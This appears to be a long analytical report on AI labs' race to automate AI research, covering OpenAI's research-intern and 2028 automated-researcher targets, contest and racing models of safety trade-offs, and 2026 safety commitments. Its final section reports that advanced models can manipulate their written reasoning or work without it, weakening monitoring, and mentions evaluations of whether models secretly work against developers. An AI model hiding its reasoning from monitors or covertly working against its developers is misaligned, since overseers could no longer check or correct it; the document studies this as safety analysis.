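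Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* combines the two motives, describing coding agents as both an "enormous moneymaker" and the tool behind faster AI research. Anthropic did the same in its prospectus, telling investors that each version of Claude helps build the next and strengthens the company's lead. A prospectus is partly a sales document, but companies can be sued over misleading statements in one, so the claim deserves more weight than an executive's remark at a conference.

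A lab can have strong research reasons to invest in coding agents without believing that leadership in coding will decide the competition. OpenAI's spending shows that it expects coding agents to make its research much better, but not that it expects its agents to stay ahead of its competitors'.

The labs don't seem to think a rival's access to their coding agents would be disastrous. OpenAI and Anthropic sell theirs to millions of people, and competitors can learn a great deal from a product they can buy. If the labs thought the best agent would decide the competition, they would have a strong reason to keep it to themselves, at least until they had used it to build the next one. They use new models internally first, but they sell most of them within months. They may need the revenue too much to wait longer, or they may think a few months' head start is enough.

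The labs could also be wrong about what matters most. In 2025, OpenAI spread its money and chips across many products, and in 2026 its executives treated that as a mistake. Concentrating on coding could be another. The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic is also weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be, because OpenAI changed course in response to Anthropic's success and might have kept Sora if Anthropic had made its money from video.

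## The labs' declared targets for automated AI researchers

In October 2025, OpenAI promised an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it met the first target on time. It has kept the second date but changed its description of the system several times, so it is no longer clear what OpenAI would have to build to meet that target.

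### What OpenAI promised in 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced both dates in a livestream on October 28, 2025. A viewer asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and Altman answered that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that he would rather aim for an automated researcher and define what that meant, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

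OpenAI's dates were more precise than its definitions of the targets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki said the intern would significantly speed up human researchers, while the 2028 system would be fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes a similar description, a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Neither description specifies how large the projects must be or how often the system must succeed. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI might "totally fail" but that the public had an interest in knowing its goals.

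Pachocki later said in an interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*) that a full researcher can work alone for longer than an intern and needs less specific instructions. An intern could try out a particular idea for improving a model, while a full researcher could work out what to try from an instruction as vague as "improve the model". The second target therefore depends on deciding and designing, the phases of research where coding skill helps least.

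OpenAI sounded confident about closing this gap. A week after the livestream, its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the company's systems as "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", citing their ability to beat the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. But research often lacks the clear problems and known answers of those competitions. By March 2026, Pachocki was using AI to finish experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. He still wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

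### The claim to have built a research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

As evidence, it reported that its agents were running for about three times as many hours as its research staff worked, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It also said that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, that one team had stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong, and that agents were succeeding at more of the tasks researchers gave them.

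The running time is the weakest of these because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full agent-workday to the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as three days of "research output" for every human day, and *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that it could sound like additional researchers. The record number of experiments is also hard to interpret because OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025. If each researcher ran 50% more experiments with 50% more chips, the agents might have contributed nothing to the increase.

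The drop in activity on the help channel is more convincing evidence. Researchers stopped asking colleagues for help there, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't move their questions to another channel run by people. Solving technical problems for busy researchers is useful work for an intern, but it is only part of the job.

The success rates come closest to testing the definition, but they don't cover its most demanding part, which is work that would take a skilled person three days, or about 24 hours. The longest tasks for which OpenAI gave a figure take a person four to eight hours, and people had stepped in on more than half of the successful ones. That is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction. The definition also requires only that the system "can" carry out three-day tasks. An agent that finished 10% of them would meet it, as would one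 that finished 90%, though the second would be much more useful to a lab.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The criticism is fair, especially since OpenAI released the detailed definition when it announced success. Judging by their stated preferences, OpenAI's researchers find the agents at least as useful as a junior colleague. OpenAI's claim is plausible as worded, but the company has not published evidence that its agents regularly complete work that takes days.

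### How the 2028 target changed

Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) described the second target more modestly in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, working "in tandem" with its staff. They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing.

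The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interprets this as a retreat from full autonomy and leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. OpenAI may have found the original goal too hard or decided it didn't want to reach it. It still considered automated research important, as Altman and Pachocki predicted in the same OpenAI post that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years.

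In September, OpenAI described the goal as an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. Two days later, Kahn still described a system that could set its own research questions with less human input. Readers of the same announcement could therefore expect quite different systems in 2028.

Field drew three phases from his interviews with researchers, and they help to distinguish these versions. In the first phase, coding agents speed up researchers but need oversight. In the second, AI collaborates by making design decisions and proposing research problems, while people guide the overall goals. In the third, AI carries out whole cycles of research, and human oversight makes the results worse. OpenAI's 2025 description was close to the third phase. Its June 2026 description could fit the second, or even an advanced form of the first.

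The table compares OpenAI's targets with a forecast by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. His forecast isn't a target, but people often mention it alongside OpenAI's dates.

| Target or forecast | Date | Length of task | Human role | Who judges success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | September 2026 | Up to a few days | Directs the work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's automated researcher, as described in October 2025 | March 2028 | "Larger research projects" | Little or none during a project | Not specified |
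| The same target, June 2026 | March 2028 | Not specified | Works in tandem with AI | Not specified |
| The same target, September 2026 | March 2028 | Not specified | Supervises | Not specified |
| Clark's forecast | End of 2028 | Building an entire successor model | None | Not specified |

OpenAI has also tried to distinguish its target from full recursive self-improvement (RSI), which would need no people. In a September 2026 post, it wrote that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In November, OpenAI added that its reports on research automation "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI".

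These statements are consistent with a supervised automated researcher, but in practice that could differ little from full RSI. Suppose agents propose a hundred experiments, run them, choose the best changes and train the next model, while a person reads a summary and approves it. The person is supervising, but AI has done nearly all the research. How much this differs from full RSI depends on whether the supervisor understands the work well enough to reject it. Pachocki seems to recognize this problem. Kahn reports that he wrote that the main challenge of automating AI research is doing so "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", rather than getting there at all.

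According to Kumari, Pachocki also strongly expects current progress to lead to RSI in the broader sense, with AI systems increasingly helping to improve their successors. So OpenAI is working toward supervised automation, expects the supervised systems to grow more capable, and says it has not decided to remove the human supervisors.

OpenAI has since proposed another condition. Around the start of December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise those limits as safety techniques improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits. If labs adopted them, OpenAI might have to delay or restrict its automated researcher even if it knew how to build one.

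### Other labs and the forecasts of their leaders

In his May 2026 essay, Clark lists organizations that want to automate AI research. He gives a date only for OpenAI. He mentions Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers and calls Google DeepMind "the most circumspect of the big three", quoting its position that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible". That position sets a condition but no deadline, and it covers only research on making AI safe.

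Clark also names two startups. Recursive Superintelligence wants to automate AI research, and Mirendil describes its goal as "building systems that excel at AI R&D". Both were founded for this work, which OpenAI does alongside a large product business. They can concentrate on research, but they can't test their agents on a frontier lab's existing models, code and experiments.

Anthropic has published measurements that could serve as targets, such as the share of its research that Claude leads. Publishing that share doesn't commit Anthropic to raising it, but a lab could set a target by promising to reach a certain share by a certain date.

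Clark sees at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its successor on its own by the end of 2028. This is his personal forecast, not an Anthropic goal. He calls it a "reluctant" view and isn't sure society is ready for the consequences.

Clark's forecast also describes a different event from OpenAI's target. If AI did half of OpenAI's research in March 2028, OpenAI would meet the target as it described it in June 2026, but Clark's forecast would still be unfulfilled because people did the rest. His forecast could also come true even if every lab kept people in charge, because it requires only that a system could plausibly build its successor.

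Clark thinks a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, and he expects the first demonstration to involve a smaller model. He thinks frontier models may take longer because they cost much more and rely on the work of many people. A lab could therefore announce a "self-improving" AI that had built only a small successor. That would be a technical achievement, but it wouldn't mean the lab could hand the development of its next frontier model to AI.

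Other leaders have been less precise. At the time of the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki said that deep learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence, TechCrunch reports. Field writes that Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the startup Thinking Machines signed a public warning that frontier companies "could be close to automating AI research". The warning gives no date, so nobody can later prove it wrong.

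Researchers outside management are divided. Of the 21 people who gave Field a clear answer, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the work of human AI researchers. He found more skepticism at universities than at the labs, and his interviewees offered three explanations: lab staff have watched AI improve faster than they expected, people who believe in the technology are more likely to join a lab, and labs have investors to impress. The first is a reason to trust the labs' forecasts more, and the other two are reasons to trust them less.

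### Meeting a target without faster progress

None of the definitions in the table requires AI to improve any faster. OpenAI's 2028 target, "a significant fraction of our research", could already have been met in 2026 or still be far off, depending on how OpenAI measures research. In August, agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, which is about three-quarters of the total working time (3.1/4.1). But according to Infobae, researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for the pre-training of GPT-6 Astra, so by that measure agents did none of the research.

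A lab could also use automation to save money. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and agents become able to do half their work equally well. The lab may do more research if it keeps all 100 people, but if it cuts its staff to 50, AI does half the research and the lab improves its models no faster than before.

A shortage of chips could have the same effect. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 1,000 experiments a year and its researchers already have more good ideas than they can test. If agents take over 600 of the experiments, the lab still runs 1,000. Its progress speeds up only if the agents choose better experiments, run them with less computing power, or free researchers to improve the other 400.

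The date for OpenAI's first target passed without a clear jump in publicly recorded progress. OpenAI's estimate of how fast the frontier has advanced since August 2025 is only slightly higher than Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the difference may come from measurement. It is also early to judge, since the agents' work in September may improve only models that OpenAI releases months later. TechRadar points out that more research activity doesn't establish faster scientific progress.

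A lab's work can also speed up before it has an automated researcher. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, even though Claude did none of the company's research with full autonomy. A rival that waited for Anthropic to announce an automated researcher would have missed most of that change.

### What announcing a target does

A public target can help a lab raise money. According to The Decoder, Altman also said in the October 2025 livestream that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure and would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to sustain its plans. OpenAI had just completed a corporate restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. A date for an automated researcher gives investors a reason to think the spending will pay off before the money runs out. It is hard to know how many investors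 relied on that date, but some were willing to put $500 million into Recursive Superintelligence for the goal alone.

It can also attract researchers who want to work on the problem, which is one way labs end up with staff who believe in it. But the target may make OpenAI less welcoming to beginners. At a conference in July 2026, The Information found AI PhDs lining up at OpenAI's booth just as human internships at the company seemed likely to become scarce. If agents replace interns, OpenAI saves money now but may train fewer people to become the senior researchers it still needs to choose research directions and supervise the agents.

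Competitors pay attention to these announcements. Clark cites OpenAI's September 2026 date as evidence that the industry is trying to automate AI research, and he counts the money behind such goals as a reason to expect progress. His essay shows how one lab's goals can make a leader at another lab expect automation sooner, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed its plans because of OpenAI's date.

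The changes in wording make this more dangerous. A rival that remembers the October 2025 announcement may think it has until March 2028 to match a fully autonomous researcher, and might rush to keep up with a system that OpenAI isn't planning to build. OpenAI now promises something that could be much less capable.

The labs also respond to each other's cautious statements, so a public announcement can push rivals toward restraint as well as speed. Altman and Pachocki raised the possibility of slowing AI development a few days after Anthropic did, and OpenAI's December proposal came a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive presented his own.

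Finally, outsiders can check whether a lab has met a specific target, which they could not do with a vague promise of AGI. Because OpenAI named a month, journalists could ask in September 2026 whether it had succeeded and see which parts of its definition lacked evidence. OpenAI wants the law to require labs to track and report their progress toward recursive self-improvement, and says it will keep publishing its own measurements in the meantime.

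However, outsiders can check only what OpenAI discloses, and its December proposal has the same weakness. OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and other tests. But Pachocki acknowledged that labs can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the scores miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that others can't verify OpenAI's published scores because OpenAI calculates them with internal code.

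OpenAI could make the 2028 target easier to judge by fixing the test in advance. For example, it could promise that its system will complete eight out of ten research projects that would each take a skilled person three months, with outside researchers choosing the projects and judging the results. That test would measure only what the system can do. To learn whether the system had sped up AI progress, outsiders would also need to know how quickly OpenAI's models were improving and how much extra computing power the company was using.

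## How a single decisive capability changes the incentive to race

A lab that expects one capability to decide the competition has more to gain by winning and more to lose by coming second. Economists study such incentives with contest models, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize and the losers don't get their effort back. These models show which assumptions make a race more or less intense, but they can't predict what a particular lab will do.

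### Spending to win a prize

The best-known contest model comes from Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. In its simplest version, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so a lab that spends 30 against a rival's 10 wins 75% of the time. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) describes a more general version with a parameter r, in which a lab that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability

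x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The parameter r measures how strongly effort decides the result. A lab that spends 30 against a rival's 10 wins 63% of the time at r = 0.5 and 84% of the time at r = 1.5. For AI labs, r would be low if luck or customers' habits often let the lab with weaker research win, and high if the lab with slightly better research nearly always won.

Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize worth V. If both spend x dollars, one more dollar raises a lab's chance of winning by r/(4x), which is worth rV/(4x). Each lab keeps spending until the extra dollar's value falls to one dollar, so each spends rV/4. The table shows the results for V = 100.

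| r | Each lab spends | Each lab's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 |

Each lab wins half the time in every row. Both would be better off if they both spent less, but a lab that cut its spending alone would lose more often.

A formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) extends this to more competitors. At r = 1, each of five labs would spend 16, compared with 25 for each of two labs, but total spending would be 80 instead of 50.

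A more decisive contest doesn't always lead to more effort. In the Tullock contest, two labs together already spend as much as the prize is worth at r = 2. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) analyzes a different contest, in which effort peaks at an intermediate level of competitive pressure. Beyond that level, players randomize their effort and spend less on average.

### Two fields or one contest

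The same model shows how much specialization can reduce rivalry. Suppose coding and video are separate fields, with r = 1 in both. Lab A values winning in coding at 50 and in video at 10, and lab B the reverse. A lab that values a prize at a spends a²b/(a + b)² against a rival that values it at b. Each lab therefore spends about 6.9 in its own field and 1.4 in the other, or 8.3 in total. It wins its own field five times out of six and expects a total profit of 35.

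Now suppose that whoever wins in coding also wins in video. Both labs then compete for a single prize worth 60, and each spends 15. Spending rises by 80%, and each lab's expected profit falls from 35 to 15. Before, Lab B faced a rival that didn't care much about video, but now it has to win in coding to keep its video business.

Having two fields softens the race only if the labs value them differently. If both labs valued each field at 30, each would spend 7.5 per field, or 15 in total, the same as in the single contest. A decisive capability therefore changes the race most among labs that would otherwise have specialized in different fields. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell similar products to similar customers, so they have less specialization to lose.

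Coding could also increase the total prize if winning in coding opened markets that nobody can serve yet. In the Tullock contest, doubling the prize doubles the labs' spending, so they still spend the same share of the prize. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that this share can rise with the prize when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Labs that bid against each other for scarce chips may face such rising costs.

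### Giving up safety to win

Tullock's model covers only how much the labs spend. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors that choose how much safety to give up. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

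Armstrong and colleagues model an AI race in which a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. They call e "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Specialization would keep e low among AI labs, because a lab that lost in coding could still do well elsewhere. If coding decided the whole competition, e would be closer to 1.

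The maximum capability, µ, determines whether skill or risk-taking matters more. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all precautions, which can make up for almost any lack of skill when µ is 1 but often isn't enough when µ is 4.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning without the cut, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams lowers that chance, so each team has less to lose from cutting safety.

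The table uses their formulas to calculate the probability of a disaster when enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all of these cases except a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

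Knowledge of teams' capabilities also tends to raise the risk. A team that knows it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut safety, while a team that doesn't know where its rivals stand has to allow for the chance that it is already far ahead. But this effect depends on enmity and can reverse. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% if they know everyone's capability and 56% if they know only their own.

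In the same two-team race with everyone's capability known, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 42% to 67%. This is the model's best support for the fear that a decisive capability makes labs less careful. However, a decisive capability could also make skill more important. If a lab with better coding agents stays ahead even when its rivals skip their safety tests, the rivals gain little by skipping them, and the relevant column is closer to µ = 4.

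### When a lab that is behind takes more risk

In the Armstrong model, the race is most dangerous when the two best teams are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, finds that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. In its model, two players gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a player can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both players.

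Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level can hope to win without cheating, and those far behind give up. A runner who is somewhat behind may be able to win, but only by cutting a corner.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose a lab will lose if it waits, and losing is e times as bad for it as a disaster. It could instead gamble by releasing an undertested AI model, with a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of losing anyway. If the harm from a disaster is set to 1, the gamble's expected harm is 0.2 + 0.4e, which is less than the harm from waiting if e is more than about 0.33. If the lab is so far behind that the gamble has only a 5% chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, e has to be more than 0.8. A lab therefore gambles if losing is bad enough and it has a realistic chance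 of winning. A single decisive capability makes losing worse, but doesn't by itself give a lab that is far behind such a chance.

The two models give different predictions for close races because they make different assumptions about progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety only slows a team down, so evenly matched teams have a strong incentive to give it up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing team that catches up also learns how to deploy the same capability more safely. If coding agents help labs test and control their models as much as they help labs build them, the second assumption is more realistic.

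There is some experimental evidence on how laggards behave, but it comes from games with much lower stakes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led human players to develop unsafely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game. In each round, a company moves one step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. After a hidden number of rounds, nine on average, the company in front wins a prize. A company that is two steps behind a safe leader therefore needs four unsafe rounds to draw level. Each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned, but doesn't endanger its rival. People who risk their own winnings in such a game might not accept a risk to everyone.

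### A race that starts with automated coding

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds research automation to the race. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. AI speeds up its own development along the way, so the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

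Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make their models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but considers only its own share of the danger.

Gan varies how much finishing early affects who wins the prize. The second column below, calculated from the model's formula, shows how much a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival.

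| How decisive an early finish is | Effect of a year's head start | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 1.6 times | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 2.5 times | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 6 times | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In the baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time. The labs can race hard even when the contest is far from winner-take-all.

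Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability, so these probabilities aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers during the race, which would give them a reason to use their chips for something else. The more useful result is how much the labs' behavior changes when the contest becomes more or less decisive.

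Better safety research reduces risk less than it might in both Gan's model and Stafford's. When every lab in Gan's model spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs also race faster. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer can even increase the total risk, because players then deploy versions they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

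The incentive to race also depends on the number of labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### Laggards that give up and leaders that can wait

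A decisive capability could also make the race less intense if one lab gets far enough ahead. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, but lab A's coding agents make each dollar it spends on research count as four. In equilibrium, each lab spends 16 instead of 25, and A wins 80% of the time. If A's dollars count as nine, each lab spends only 9. The laggard spends less because it is unlikely to win, and the leader can therefore spend less and still stay ahead.

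A more decisive contest makes equal rivals compete harder, but it also makes a laggard give up sooner. At r = 1.5, the laggard would lose money by matching the leader's spending once each of the leader's dollars counted for more than about 1.6 of its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that actors who learn they are far behind may give up the prize, which lowers the risk. But an actor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and raise the risk.

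A wider lead also lets the leader choose more safety. In the Armstrong model, when the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its closest rival could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the rival 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so it has no reason to cut safety that far. With the same lead but enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.3.

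Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar role for the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of the safety research, both face a risk of disaster. In one equilibrium, the follower races to catch up while the leader advances a chosen distance past the safety research, then pauses until either the research or the follower catches up.

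This restraint depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk is low enough, restraint cannot last and the firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms could settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what they expect of each other. At high levels, racing at full speed is not an equilibrium because the firms have too much to lose.

Caution is also easier when rivals quickly copy every advance, because a lab then gains little by moving faster. Gan considers an ideal case in which all labs publish their findings about capabilities at once. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a risk they all face, so they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. The effect is weaker when copying takes months, because the lab that makes a discovery still gets a head start.

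### Agreeing on one limit

Labs or governments might find one decisive capability easier to control than many, because an agreement would have to cover every field that could give a lab a lasting advantage. If automated AI research is the only such field, limiting the computing power each lab uses for it might be enough. In Gan's model, a common limit of this kind reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. When one lab adopts the same limit alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

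A more decisive contest makes an agreement more valuable but cheating more tempting. Suppose two equal labs competing for a prize of 100 agree to spend only 10 each, so each expects a profit of 40. The table shows what happens if one secretly spends 20.

| r | Profit without an agreement | Profit if both keep it | Cheater's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 40 | 38.6 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 40 | 53.9 |

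At r = 0.5, the agreement is worth little, but a lab gains nothing by doubling its spending. At r = 1.5, the agreement more than triples each lab's profit, and a lab that doubles its spending gains another 13.9. An agreement about a decisive capability therefore needs reliable monitoring. Monitoring is easier with only one capability to watch, but labs do much of their research with unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals see new capabilities only after a delay, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

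The kind of agreement the labs need also depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the party that starts and causes the same expected harm to both. If both start, the harm doubles. With an expected harm of 0.75, each party gains 0.25 by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up with −0.5 rather than the 0 they would get if neither started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back needs enforcement. If the harm is 0.25, both gain even when both start, and if it is 1.5, neither wants to start.

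Conitzer assumes for simplicity that a rival's RSI hurts a party only through the shared harm. If RSI decides the competition, a party also loses when its rival succeeds. If that loss is 0.5, the prisoner's dilemma begins at an expected harm of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so racing can leave the parties worse off even when the technology is only half as dangerous.

Enforcement matters less if a second recursive self-improvement (RSI) process adds no danger to the first, for example because RSI is either always safe or always catastrophic. With an expected harm of 1.5, each party then wants to wait unless the other starts, so they mainly need to convince each other that they will wait. Conitzer suggests that a clearly defined red line could turn a gradual process into a definite decision. That would make it easier to tell whether a party had broken a promise to wait.

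A leader could also offer to share other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, as *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes. This exchange can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the rivals. A lab that believed coding would decide the competition might also want more than help in other fields before it gave up the race.

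### When each side is right

The size of the gap between labs largely determines which of these arguments applies. The table assumes that the labs believe coding will decide the competition.

| Gap between the labs | What the lab behind is likely to do | What the leader is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Small, and rivals know it | Spend heavily and cut safety to get ahead | Do the same to stay ahead |
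| Moderate, with a realistic chance for the laggard | Gamble on an undertested model if losing is costly enough | Hurry too, if it expects the laggard to gamble |
| Large, and hard to close | Give up or wait | Spend less and take more care |

The leading labs have similar published benchmark scores, and leads have often lasted only weeks or months. On that evidence, the arguments about laggards giving up and leaders slowing down don't yet apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though they may apply to labs with far fewer chips. If a lab secretly had a much larger lead, it could be careful without falling behind, but rivals that didn't know about the lead would keep racing.

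Close competition needn't make labs reckless if they know they can copy one another quickly, or if they believe a disaster would ruin them too. It is most dangerous when a small advantage seems permanent, labs can hide their progress, and their leaders think the risk is low or will mostly fall on others.

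## What has happened to safety practice

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether rivalry over coding makes labs careless. OpenAI and Anthropic were selling similar coding agents to the same customers that year, and their safety practice became worse in some ways. Anthropic dropped an important promise in February, and OpenAI gave outside inspectors less access than its chief executive had pledged. But both labs also halted some of their training, OpenAI gave up a planned release, and by December the heads of both companies were proposing limits on their own technology.

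### Why automated research strains safety checks

A better research agent, unlike a better video model, changes how a lab works as well as what it can sell, and it can leave less time for safety. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every six months and tests each one for six weeks, about a quarter of the time between models. If agents cut that time to three months, the same tests take up almost half of it. The lab then has to test faster, release later, or start building the next model before it has finished checking the last one.

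Agents also produce more work than people can review. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change and looks for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had let those bugs through, so the reviewer is valuable as an extra check, but it would be a poor replacement for people because it would have missed the other two-thirds.

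Safety checks just before a release also come too late for a research agent, because the lab may already have used it for weeks to write training code and run experiments. The lab therefore has to monitor the agent while it works, often by reading the model's written reasoning. According to Kahn, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that this method was becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without it. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

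### Promises that became weaker

The clearest evidence that competition weakened a safeguard comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the conditions under which the company will develop and release more capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Leads at the frontier have often lasted only weeks or months, so Anthropic may rarely be far enough ahead for the policy to require a pause.

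OpenAI's commitment to outside inspection also shrank. In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But OpenAI decides what they can see based on the needs of each evaluation. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of Altman's promise.

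The agreements still give outsiders more access than they had before. Apollo, for example, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. In this case, rivalry seems to have helped safety, since Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's.

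OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it that week.

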